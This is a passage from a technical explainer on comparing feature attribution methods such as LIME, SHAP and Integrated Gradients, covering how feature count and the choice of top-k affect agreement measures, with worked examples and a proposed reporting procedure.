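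| d | Dense case, top-5 feature agreement | Dense case, rank correlation | Sparse case, top-5 feature agreement | Sparse case, rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 54 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1000 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.015 |

In the dense case, top-5 agreement falls by more than half and rank correlation rises slightly, even though the relationship between the methods is the same in every row. In the sparse case, top-5 agreement stays perfect and rank correlation falls almost to zero. A researcher who used only top-5 lists would therefore find growing disagreement only in the dense case, while one who used only rank correlation would find it only in the sparse case.

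Rank correlation also depends on how the methods score features that don't matter. In the last row, it is only 0.015 in the sparse case because the methods order 995 of the 1,000 features at random. If both methods scored those 995 features exactly zero, they would all tie at the average rank of 503, and the rank correlation would be 1. It would still be 0.99998 if the methods put the five strong features in opposite orders. If only one method returned exact zeros and the other returned noise, the correlation would be about 0.12.

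The gradient is exactly zero for an input that the model ignores, whereas LIME may give the same input a small nonzero score because of sampling error. If an analyst limits LIME to a few nonzero coefficients, the remaining features score zero even if they have some effect. These differences matter more when inputs have many features, because more of them can be unimportant.

The result on the gas data could therefore mean that LIME and KernelSHAP ranked different readings as most important than the gradient-based methods did. It could also mean that all the methods put the same few readings at the top and that LIME and KernelSHAP only ordered the other hundred or so differently, which wouldn't matter to someone who reads only the top five. Top-k agreement on the same four tables would help to tell these two explanations apart, but Krishna and colleagues limited this comparison to measures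 over the full ranking.

### Adding random features

A stronger test changes the number of features within one dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this to check whether their training method, which rewards a network when its attributions agree, makes the attributions uninformative. They doubled the number of features in three small tabular datasets by adding random features with no predictive value, then counted how often each attribution method put at least one random feature in its top five. The next table gives the percentages for networks trained in the ordinary way.

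| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 30.4 | 22.6 | 11.8 |
| SHAP | 17.1 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Gradient times Input | 43.2 | 24.8 | 15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Random ranking | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

All the methods did far better than chance, but some listed random features much more often than others. The experiment didn't measure agreement between methods on the enlarged tables, but the percentages limit how high it could have been. On Bank Marketing, Gradient times Input listed a random feature for 43.2% of predictions and Integrated Gradients for practically none, so their top-5 lists must have differed in at least 43% of cases. Their average feature agreement could still have been as high as 0.91, so the random features need not have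 caused severe disagreement.

The length of the list partly explains why useless features appeared in it. Bank Marketing has six real features, so a random one enters the top five if it outranks two of them. Gradient times Input makes this easy, because it gives a low score to any real feature whose value is close to zero. To enter a top-2 list, a random feature would have to outrank five of the six.

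Integrated Gradients behaved much like Vanilla Gradient in these tests, although the two disagreed strongly on COMPAS. On the original California Housing table, they put 87% of feature pairs in the same order. The software probably left out the final multiplication by the feature's change from the baseline, as seems to have happened in the benchmark used by Li and colleagues. If so, this omission partly explains why adding random features affected Integrated Gradients so little.

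Doubling the number of features led SmoothGrad to list a random feature for 43.1% of predictions on Bank Marketing but only 0.3% on California Housing. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the Bank Marketing networks to produce more consistent attributions, the first figure fell to 0.1%, even though the number of features stayed the same. The shape of the network's function clearly mattered more here than the number of features did.

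### Adding useful, useless and duplicate features

Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *I Choose You*, studied whether LIME and SHAP agree more when the analyst selects a few features before training the model. They began with artificial datasets, each with five informative features and 10 to 50 added features of a single kind: more informative features, exact copies, linear combinations of existing features, or pure noise. For each kind and number, they generated 250 datasets of 1,000 examples. They then trained random forests on either all the features or ten selected ones.

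Their main measure corresponds to sign agreement at k = 5, since it counts a feature only if it appears in both top-5 lists with the same sign. Agreement between LIME and SHAP fell significantly when they added informative features and kept them all, but stayed almost constant when they selected ten features. This is the clearest evidence here that adding features can reduce top-k agreement.

Chance explains a small part of the fall in sign agreement. As the number of features rises from 15 to 55, the agreement expected by chance drops from 0.17 to 0.05. If the chance-corrected agreement stayed at 0.6, the measured value would fall only from 0.67 to 0.62.

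Another likely cause is that the data generator divides the predictive information among all the informative features. As their number grows, each matters less, and more features have similar scores near the cut-off. In the dense case above, top-5 agreement falls under these conditions even when the methods are as similar as before. The experiment kept k at five, so the lists covered 33% of the features at the start and 9% at the end.

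With useless features, by contrast, LIME and SHAP agreed more when the forest used every feature than when it used ten chosen at random. When 50 useless features are added to five informative ones, a random selection of ten contains only 0.9 informative features on average, so the methods have to fill most of their top-5 lists with noise. The sign agreement expected by chance is higher for the smaller set (0.25 for ten features and 0.05 for 55), so correcting for chance would make the difference even larger.

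The tests with exact copies show that agreement can vary at the same d. Several selection methods kept ten features, but LIME and SHAP agreed less after SelectKBest, which scores each feature separately, than after three methods that test how much the features help a classifier. In the worst case, all ten features from SelectKBest could be copies of one feature. LIME and SHAP would then have no real basis for ranking them, and random top-5 lists would share half of their features on average. Agreement was highest with a method that keeps one feature from each group of correlated features. That method could form only five groups, and with five features the top-5 lists always match, so only the signs can differ.

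High agreement in these experiments didn't always mean a better model. When Dietz and colleagues added informative features, random selection produced the most agreement on the order of features but much lower accuracy. They suggest that a random selection may contain only one strong feature, which both methods then rank first.

### Feature selection on real network traffic

The same researchers then trained neural networks and random forests on three real network-intrusion datasets: CICIDS2017 (77 features before preprocessing), Edge-IIoTset (35) and CIDDS-001 (14). Reducing the number of features had mixed effects. On CICIDS2017, going from about 70 features to ten raised agreement on the neural network only marginally with most selection methods. The method with the largest gain also lowered the network's performance by roughly 5%.

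A small gain in agreement may disappear after a correction for chance. Reducing the number of features from 70 to 10 raises the chance level of sign agreement at k = 5 from 0.04 to 0.25. If the measured agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.55 as a result, the corrected agreement would fall from 0.48 to 0.40. The measured agreement would have to reach 0.61 to keep the corrected agreement at 0.48.

Agreement didn't follow the number of features across the three datasets either. LIME and SHAP agreed more on Edge-IIoTset than on CIDDS-001, which has fewer than half as many features. On the random forest, the two methods' top features matched almost perfectly even without feature selection, and some selection methods made agreement worse. Dietz and colleagues suspect that Edge-IIoTset has a few highly indicative features. That would resemble the sparse case, in which top-5 agreement stays high however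 many weak features a table contains.

Another drawback of selecting features is that it changes the model. In a small example, Dietz and colleagues predicted the sum of two highly correlated inputs. A linear regression with both inputs had a mean squared error of zero. Removing one input raised the error to 0.53, and removing the other instead raised it to 69.8. Attributions before and after selection can therefore describe models that behave quite differently, so a change in agreement may not be due to the number of features.

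### An experiment to separate the causes

The next table lists the main differences that can be mistaken for an effect of the number of features, and how an experiment could control for each.

| Difference | How it can look like an effect of d | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A network trained on more features may be more irregular | Keep the model's predictions fixed, then train many networks at each d |
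| Correlation | Wide tables often contain features that are nearly copies | Vary correlation and d separately |
| Number of important features | A top-5 list may cover all of them in one table and few in another | Vary this number and d separately |
| Sampling | The same number of samples gives noisier rankings on wide inputs | Add samples until repeated runs agree equally well at each d |
| List length | A fixed k is a shrinking share of the features | Report a fixed k and a fixed share, both corrected for chance |

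Adding inputs that a trained seven-input network ignores doesn't change its predictions. The gradients and exact Shapley values of the original seven features also stay the same, and every added feature gets a score of zero. So if two exact methods agree on the top five features at d = 7, they must also agree at d = 128, provided that each gives at least five features a nonzero score. Any drop in agreement would have to come from estimation error or from an agreement measure that is affected by the extra features.

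Under the same noise assumptions as before, the largest error among the ignored features would typically be about 0.013 at 2,000 samples and d = 128, too small to displace a real feature with a score of 0.05. At 200 samples, it would be about 0.066, and ignored features would often enter the list. Running each method twice on the same prediction would reveal this.

The second step is to split features without changing the predictions. Suppose a linear model has weights of 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for age, and a person is one unit above average on each. Vanilla Gradient and SHAP then give identical scores, and both rank income and debt as the top two. Now suppose an analyst replaces income with five sources of income that add up to it, each 0.2 units above average. Vanilla Gradient gives every source a score of 0.5, because an extra unit from any source has the same effect, while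 SHAP gives each source 0.1.

Vanilla Gradient's top two features are now two sources of income, while SHAP's are debt and age. Feature agreement at k = 2 has fallen from 1 to 0, although the model makes the same prediction for the same person. Even at k = 5, which is close to the original share of two features in three, the lists have only three features in common, the minimum possible for seven features. Going from three features to seven has created real disagreement, because SHAP divides the importance of income among its sources and Vanilla Gradient doesn't.

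The third step is to train new networks on data with added features, as Dietz and colleagues did with random forests. The experiment would vary d, the number of important features and the correlation between features independently, with many datasets and networks for each combination. It would measure top-k agreement as well as rank correlation, both over all features and over the important ones alone. If agreement fell only when the added features were correlated, the gas data would be a poor guide to wide tables in general. If agreement also fell when the features were independent, the number of important ones was fixed and there were enough samples, that would be much stronger evidence that the number of features itself increases disagreement between methods.

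## How to choose k

Analysts choose k either to decide how many features to show a person or to compare methods. The number to show depends on how much the person can read and what they will do with the list. A comparison requires lists that differ only because the methods rank features differently. Adapting k to each attribution can help the reader, but it can also make two methods seem to disagree when they differ only in how many features they list.

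Researchers often give little reason for their choice of k. Kamp and colleagues noted in 2024 that k is usually a fixed number between 1 and 10. In their ten-item reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state what counts as a feature and whether they applied a threshold to the scores, but they don't ask for k.

### Common rules applied to one attribution

Suppose a method gives the ten tokens of a short text these scores, which add up to 1.

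| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The usual rules select between one and six of them.

| Rule | k | Tokens selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed number, here six | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| A tenth of the tokens | 1 | 2 |
| A quarter of the tokens | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 and perhaps 5 |
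| Every score above 0.1 | 3 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Every score more than 20% above the average | 3 | 2, 3, 5 |
| The number that human annotators marked, here four | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| The fewest tokens that hold 80% of the total | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| Everything above the largest gap | 3 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Peak detection | 2 | 2, 5 |

The fixed number of six comes from Jesus and colleagues (2021), who, according to Kamp and colleagues, showed fraud analysts the top six features and measured how this affected the accuracy and speed of their decisions. Bastings and colleagues (2022) used one or two because they were looking for specific shortcut words in a controlled experiment. Both studies had a use in mind, which is a better basis for a fixed number than habit.

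Some studies still compare methods at a fixed k. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares the top 20 tokens of five methods with the Jaccard index. It cites as one of the index's advantages that no threshold is needed once the lists exist, but the choice of 20 affects every value of the index. Two random top-20 lists have a Jaccard index of about 0.05 on a text of 200 tokens and about 0.20 on a text of 60.

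Krishna and colleagues set k to a quarter of the average news item's length, which gave k = 11 for every item. Eleven words is half of a 22-word text but an eighth of an 88-word one. Pruthi and colleagues (2022) instead set k to 10% of each input's length, which keeps the feature agreement expected by chance the same for short and long texts, apart from rounding.

Camburu and colleagues (2019) counted a token as important if its score exceeded 0.1, but used the top 5 or 10 when showing attributions to people. Kamp and colleagues object that scores tend to shrink as texts get longer, so a fixed threshold selects too few tokens. If each of the ten tokens above were split into two with half the score, the three important tokens would become six, but only four would exceed 0.1.

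*IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) avoids this by setting the threshold 20% above the score each feature would have if all were equally important. With ten features the threshold is 0.12, and with 128 it is 0.009. The 20% margin is adjustable, and the paper does not optimise it.

Human annotations can also guide the choice of k. Kamp and colleagues used e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which annotators marked 4 ± 3 tokens per pair, and they consider a fixed k near that average a valid choice. Such a k suits a reader who expects an explanation of about that length. But the annotators marked the words they thought justified the correct answer, and the model may have relied on more or fewer words.

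The largest-gap rule sorts the scores and cuts where they drop most, here between 0.18 and 0.09. The next largest drop, from 0.26 to 0.18, is only 0.01 smaller. If token 5 had scored 0.17, the rule would have returned two tokens instead of three. *Knowledge Discovery from Atomic Structures using Feature Importances* (2023) fits a smooth curve to values derived from the sorted scores. This method depends less on any single gap, but the analyst still has to choose a cut-off on the curve.

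A rule like this works well when the drop is large. *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* (2022) used an elbow method to choose how many features to use when explaining why a data point is unusual. Changing the threshold from 1 to 2.72 made no real difference, because the correct set of features usually scored very differently from any smaller set.

### Cumulative score

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, formalised the rule that sets k to the smallest number of features whose scores add up to a chosen fraction of the total. They used 80% for four tabular datasets where they did not know in advance which features were important.

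They also proved a condition under which the resulting k is stable. If the total at k features exceeds the threshold by some margin, and the total at k − 1 falls short of it by at least the same margin, small random changes in the scores are unlikely to change k. In the ten-token example, four tokens account for 0.83 of the total and three account for 0.74, so the margin is 0.03. A method whose scores vary by more than that from run to run will sometimes list three or five tokens.

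The features LIME selected varied a lot between runs. The researchers ran LIME and SHAP repeatedly on 50 predictions per table and counted the predictions for which every run selected exactly the same features.

| Method | Diabetes | Heart Disease | Mobile | Churn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 5 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| SHAP | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |

This test is strict, since a single different feature makes two selections unequal. Even so, part of the disagreement between LIME and another method under this rule would come from LIME's own noise.

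The 80% rule has a more serious problem when inputs have many features. Suppose five of 1,000 features score 0.12 each, and the other 995 share the remaining 0.40 equally. The five strong features hold 60% of the total, so the 80% rule adds 498 weak ones and returns 503 features. The largest-gap rule returns only the five strong ones. If importance is spread evenly over 128 features, the 80% rule returns 103 of them, which is too many to be practical to read.

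The cumulative score is more useful for describing a list than for choosing its length. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) used it to check a fixed k of 100 internal features per layer of a language model. Those 100 features held 75% to 85% of the total attribution in most layers, and doubling their number typically added only 5 to 10 percentage points. The same k covered much less of the first layer, where the top 100 features held only about 30%.

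### Removing features and watching the output

The rules so far use only the scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, also used the model's output. For each text, they masked the highest-scoring token, then the top two, then the top three, and so on up to a cap. Each time, they measured how much the model's output differed from its output for the full text, and they kept the k with the largest difference.

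The cap was 20% of the text for three of their datasets and 10% for the fourth, a set of biomedical abstracts. To save time on long texts, they tested lengths in steps of 2% of the text, which made the search about seven times faster with comparable results. They also tried stopping as soon as further masking had little effect, but this worked less well than searching up to the cap.

The cap can determine k. If masking each token in the example lowered the output by exactly that token's score, every further token would increase the change, so the rule would return two tokens with a cap of 20% and all ten without one. The rule returns fewer tokens than the cap allows only if masking more tokens eventually moves the output back toward its original value, for instance because some of them counted against the prediction.

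Chrysostomou and Aletras judged their explanations partly by how much the predicted class's probability falls when the selected tokens are masked. Their rule chooses k by searching for a large change in output under the same masking, so a good score on that measure is partly a result of how k was chosen. The rule is reasonable for finding which words a prediction depended on, but less suitable for comparing methods because each method's ranking produces its own k.

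### How many features repeated runs can separate

Sampling noise limits how large a useful k can be for methods such as LIME. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on the same prediction and estimated the distribution of each feature's score. They then looked for the largest k at which the separation between distributions was at least 0.9, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

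This test has two versions. The stricter one requires the features on the list to be separable from one another, so that their order is reliable. The other only requires every feature on the list to be separable from every feature off it, which is enough when the order doesn't matter.

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a separation of 0.9 means two features' average scores differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. In the ten-token example, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference must be at least 0.053. Tokens 2 and 3 are only 0.04 apart, so their order is unreliable. But the top three tokens score at least 0.09 above the rest, so a list of three passes the second test. With a standard deviation of 0.04, no list length would pass.

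On the Churn table, LIME's top six features passed the second test for about 60% of predictions, but its top four did so for only about 30%. A shorter list can be less reliable because it may include only some of a group of similar features. In simulations that kept the range of scores fixed, adding features moved the scores closer together and left fewer features with a reliable order.

The test is uninformative for Vanilla Gradient, which returns the same scores every time and so passes at every k. The researchers point out that a method that always returned the same arbitrary numbers would also pass. The test can, however, rule out a k at which repeated runs of the same method disagree.

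### Dynamic k

In 2023, Kamp and colleagues proposed a rule for text that uses the order of the tokens. They borrowed the idea from methods that detect events in a time series, where an event shows up as a peak. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the scores in the order of the tokens in the text.
2. Keep each token whose score is higher than those of both neighbours.
3. Drop any of these tokens whose score is not above the average of all the scores.
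4. Select the remaining tokens. Their number is k.

In the ten-token example, tokens 2, 5 and 8 score higher than both their neighbours. Token 8 drops out because its score of 0.09 is below the average of 0.10. That leaves tokens 2 and 5, so k is 2. This is not strictly a top-k list, because token 3 has the second-highest score, after token 2.

Kamp and colleagues deliberately skip token 3 because neighbouring tokens with high scores often belong to one phrase, such as "a man in a suit", and highlighting one word may be enough to point to it. But one word isn't always enough. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) criticises an explanation that selected "life affirming" without the "not" in front of it. Peak detection never selects two adjacent tokens, so it can leave out a necessary word in the same way.

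To test the rule, Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT on the e-SNLI pairs ten times with different random seeds. They applied their six attribution methods to the network whose attributions were closest to those of the other nine.

Kamp and colleagues first measured agreement@k at fixed values of k. LIME and Partition SHAP stood out most when k was small. For the pairs with low or medium agreement, the curves rose as k increased. Part of that rise is due to chance. Two random selections from 21 tokens, the average length they give, have an agreement@k of 0.52 at k = 1, 0.56 at k = 4 and 0.66 at k = 10.

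With dynamic k, the number of selected tokens averaged 4.5 for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Kamp and colleagues note that these averages are close to the annotators' 4 ± 3, but random scores would produce similar ones. A token has a one-in-three chance of having the highest of three random scores, and if the scores are distributed symmetrically, the highest of three exceeds the average seven times in eight. About 7/24 of the tokens would therefore count as peaks, or seven in a text of 24 tokens. So the average k is not evidence that the peaks are meaningful.

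The next table summarises the reported improvement in each method's agreement with the other methods when dynamic k replaces a fixed k.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times Input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.00 |

Dynamic k did not improve agreement compared with fixed values of k above 5. Longer lists alone would produce this pattern, because these two methods select about seven tokens under dynamic k and so have more chances to match than with a small fixed k. For pairs that include either method, agreement was 0.00 to 0.02 higher than at k = 4. Random selections would gain about 0.02 if one list grew from four tokens to seven and the other stayed between four and five. The results therefore don't show that dynamic k reveals agreement that a fixed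 k had hidden.

### The 2024 revision

In 2024, Kamp and colleagues compared twelve thresholds to find a better one. The thresholds were based on the mean, standard deviation and median of either all scores or only the positive ones. A good threshold had to give values of k close to the annotators' and make each method agree more with other methods than with a shuffled copy of its own scores.

The original threshold, the mean of all scores, failed the second condition for Integrated Gradients and, in some pairings, for Gradient times Input. Both methods give many tokens negative scores, which pull the mean towards zero, so even weak peaks exceed it. The researchers recommend using the mean of the positive scores instead. The table compares the two thresholds, with each method's agreement with its shuffled copy in brackets.

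| Method | Average k, all scores | Average k, positive scores | Highest agreement, all scores | Highest agreement, positive scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.78 (0.56) | 0.81 (0.55) |
| LIME | 5.3 | 3.6 | 0.78 (0.57) | 0.81 (0.55) |
| Vanilla Gradient | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.68 (0.56) | 0.68 (0.56) |
| Gradient times Input | 6.8 | 3.5 | 0.60 (0.59) | 0.58 (0.55) |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.3 | 3.5 | 0.59 (0.60) | 0.58 (0.55) |
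| Integrated Gradients times Input | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.64 (0.58) | 0.65 (0.55) |

For Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients, the better threshold has lower raw agreement. It produces shorter lists, which reduces chance agreement more than raw agreement. Tuning the threshold to maximise raw agreement would have kept the worse threshold for both methods.

The improvement is clearest for LIME and Partition SHAP, whose chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.49 to 0.58. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, the highest corrected agreement is only about 0.07. The revised rule only narrowly passes the test, because for four of the six methods, the lowest agreement with any other method equals the shuffled baseline to two decimals.

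The same caution applies to phrase-level agreement. With the original threshold, dynamic k raised it by up to 0.07 over a fixed k of 4, with the largest gain between Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input. These two methods selected tokens from about 3.6 phrases per input at k = 4 and from almost seven under dynamic k. With about 15 phrases per input, random selections would also gain roughly 0.07.

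### Tables and lists of unequal length

Peak detection makes no sense for most tables, because their columns have no natural order. If the ten scores above belonged to columns, swapping the third and seventh columns would raise k from two to three without changing the model or any score. Peak detection could extend to time series, which have an order, and to images, whose pixels have neighbours, but Kamp and colleagues tested it only on text.

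When a selection rule lets k vary between methods, the overlap expected by chance differs between pairs of methods as well as between inputs. On average, two random lists of lengths k₁ and k₂ drawn from d features share k₁ × k₂ / d of them, so lists of three and seven tokens from a text of 21 share one. Shuffling one method's scores and applying the selection rule again gives a chance level that also accounts for restrictions such as the ban on adjacent tokens. This procedure resembles the baseline that Kamp and colleagues used.

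An easier solution for comparisons is to use the same k for both methods. If the rule gives three features for one method and seven for the other, the analyst can compare the lists at k = 3 and again at k = 7. The analyst can then report the difference in length as a separate result, for readers who want to know how concentrated each attribution is.

### Choosing k to raise agreement

One objection to these rules is that choosing k to make methods agree assumes the agreement that the comparison was supposed to test. This objection is fully justified when the analyst picks the k with the highest agreement, because every pair of methods agrees perfectly at k = d.

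Correcting for chance doesn't remove the problem. For example, two random rankings of three features have an average corrected agreement of 0 at either k = 1 or k = 2. If we instead choose whichever k gives the higher corrected agreement for each prediction, the average is 0.25, because half of the time at least one k gives a perfect match, which scores 1, and otherwise both score −0.5. With more features, there are more values of k to choose from.

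Dynamic k is less open to the objection because it sets k from one method's scores alone. The choice of threshold in 2024 did depend on agreement, though only relative to shuffled scores, and it apparently used the same sentences as the final figures. Testing the threshold on new sentences would show how much of the result holds.

Agreement between methods can't establish the quality of either one without a known correct ranking, as Neely and colleagues argued about attention weights. A rule for k therefore needs a justification other than agreement, such as the reader's needs, the pattern of scores or the stability of repeated runs. An analyst can then choose k on one set of predictions and measure agreement on another.

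### Reporting more than one k

When comparing methods, the simplest alternative to choosing a single k is to report agreement at many values of k, along with the agreement expected by chance at each. This would distinguish high agreement on a few strong features from the overlap that any two long lists must have. A single k can't distinguish them because the agreement curve is U-shaped, so agreement can be high in both cases.

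The graph should show the chance level because readers tend to assume a wrong one. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) makes this point about genomic models, whose attributions researchers compare with known binding sites on DNA. Across 268 DNA-binding proteins, the overlap expected by chance varied 3.6-fold. The paper also warns that readers sometimes treat 0.5 as the midpoint of agreement between methods, although it is the minimum for agreement@k between two methods.

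Averaging the curve into one number still requires choosing how much weight to give each k. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trains attributions to do well in tests that add or delete features one at a time, and treats the area under the resulting curve as performance at a k drawn uniformly from all lengths. That is a sensible summary when there are ten features, but when there are 1,000, the lists people read, those of ten or fewer, get only 1% of the weight.

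Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the ranking. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports it with Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients to compare methods that trace a language model's output to its training documents. Reporting all three helps show whether two methods differ at the top or further down. It is sensible to base rank-biased overlap's parameter p on the number of features that readers usually look at.

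If the attribution has a definite use, that use can determine k in advance. A bank that gives four reasons for each refusal should compare methods at k = 4, because applicants would never see a difference at rank 20. If the use has a measurable outcome, the analyst can test several values of k. *ADAG* (2026) varied a parameter k over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in a system where a language model writes descriptions of another model's internal features from highlighted text, then scored the descriptions. The best setting used the highest percentile cutoff that still highlighted at least one distinct piece of text.

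### A procedure

The following procedure is a proposal based on the evidence and calculations above. It is not an established standard, and no study has tested it as a whole.

Before measuring agreement, the analyst should write down the purpose of the attribution, what counts as a feature, and the number of features, d. If a method uses random samples, running it several times on the same predictions shows which values of k give reproducible top-k lists. The analyst should then choose k on one set of predictions, use the same k for both methods, and report agreement on the remaining predictions alongside the agreement expected by chance.

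**Small d.** When a list of five would include more than about half of the features, it is usually best to show a person all of them, in order of importance. A reader can take in all seven COMPAS features, and leaving out the last two saves little. Rank correlation over all features compares methods without requiring a choice of k. If top-k agreement is also measured, k should be at most half of d, so that two lists can have no features in common. On COMPAS with k = 3, the agreement expected by chance is 0.43 and the minimum is 0. With so few features, average agreement over many predictions is more informative than agreement on a single prediction.

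**Large d with a few strong features.** To recognise this case, the analyst can sort each method's absolute scores and look for a steep drop at about the same rank in most predictions. The number of features above the drop is a natural k for both purposes, because longer lists mostly add features that the methods may have ranked almost at random. If this number differs between the two methods, the comparison should include both values. Rank correlation over all features is a poor measure here because it depends mainly on the unimportant ones.

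**When d is large and importance is spread widely**, the scores have no clear drop, so no k separates important features from unimportant ones. A person can still be shown 5 to 10 features, the range that Krishna and colleagues' interviewees typically read, but the list should state what fraction of the total score it covers. Five of 128 equally important features would cover only 4%, and a reader who doesn't know this may take them for the main reasons.

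To compare methods in this case, the analyst can report agreement at the k shown to readers and at several fixed percentages of the features, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%. The fixed percentages make it easier to compare datasets with different numbers of features. Rank correlation is also informative here because the lower-ranked features still matter.

Changing the features may be better than looking for the right k. Krishna and colleagues consider top-k lists meaningless for individual pixels and used them only for superpixels. On the gas measurements dataset, an analyst could add up each sensor's eight scores and rank the 16 sensors instead of the 128 readings. A top-5 list would then have a chance level of 0.31 instead of 0.04, so the correction for chance would matter more, but each entry would be a sensor that an engineer can inspect.
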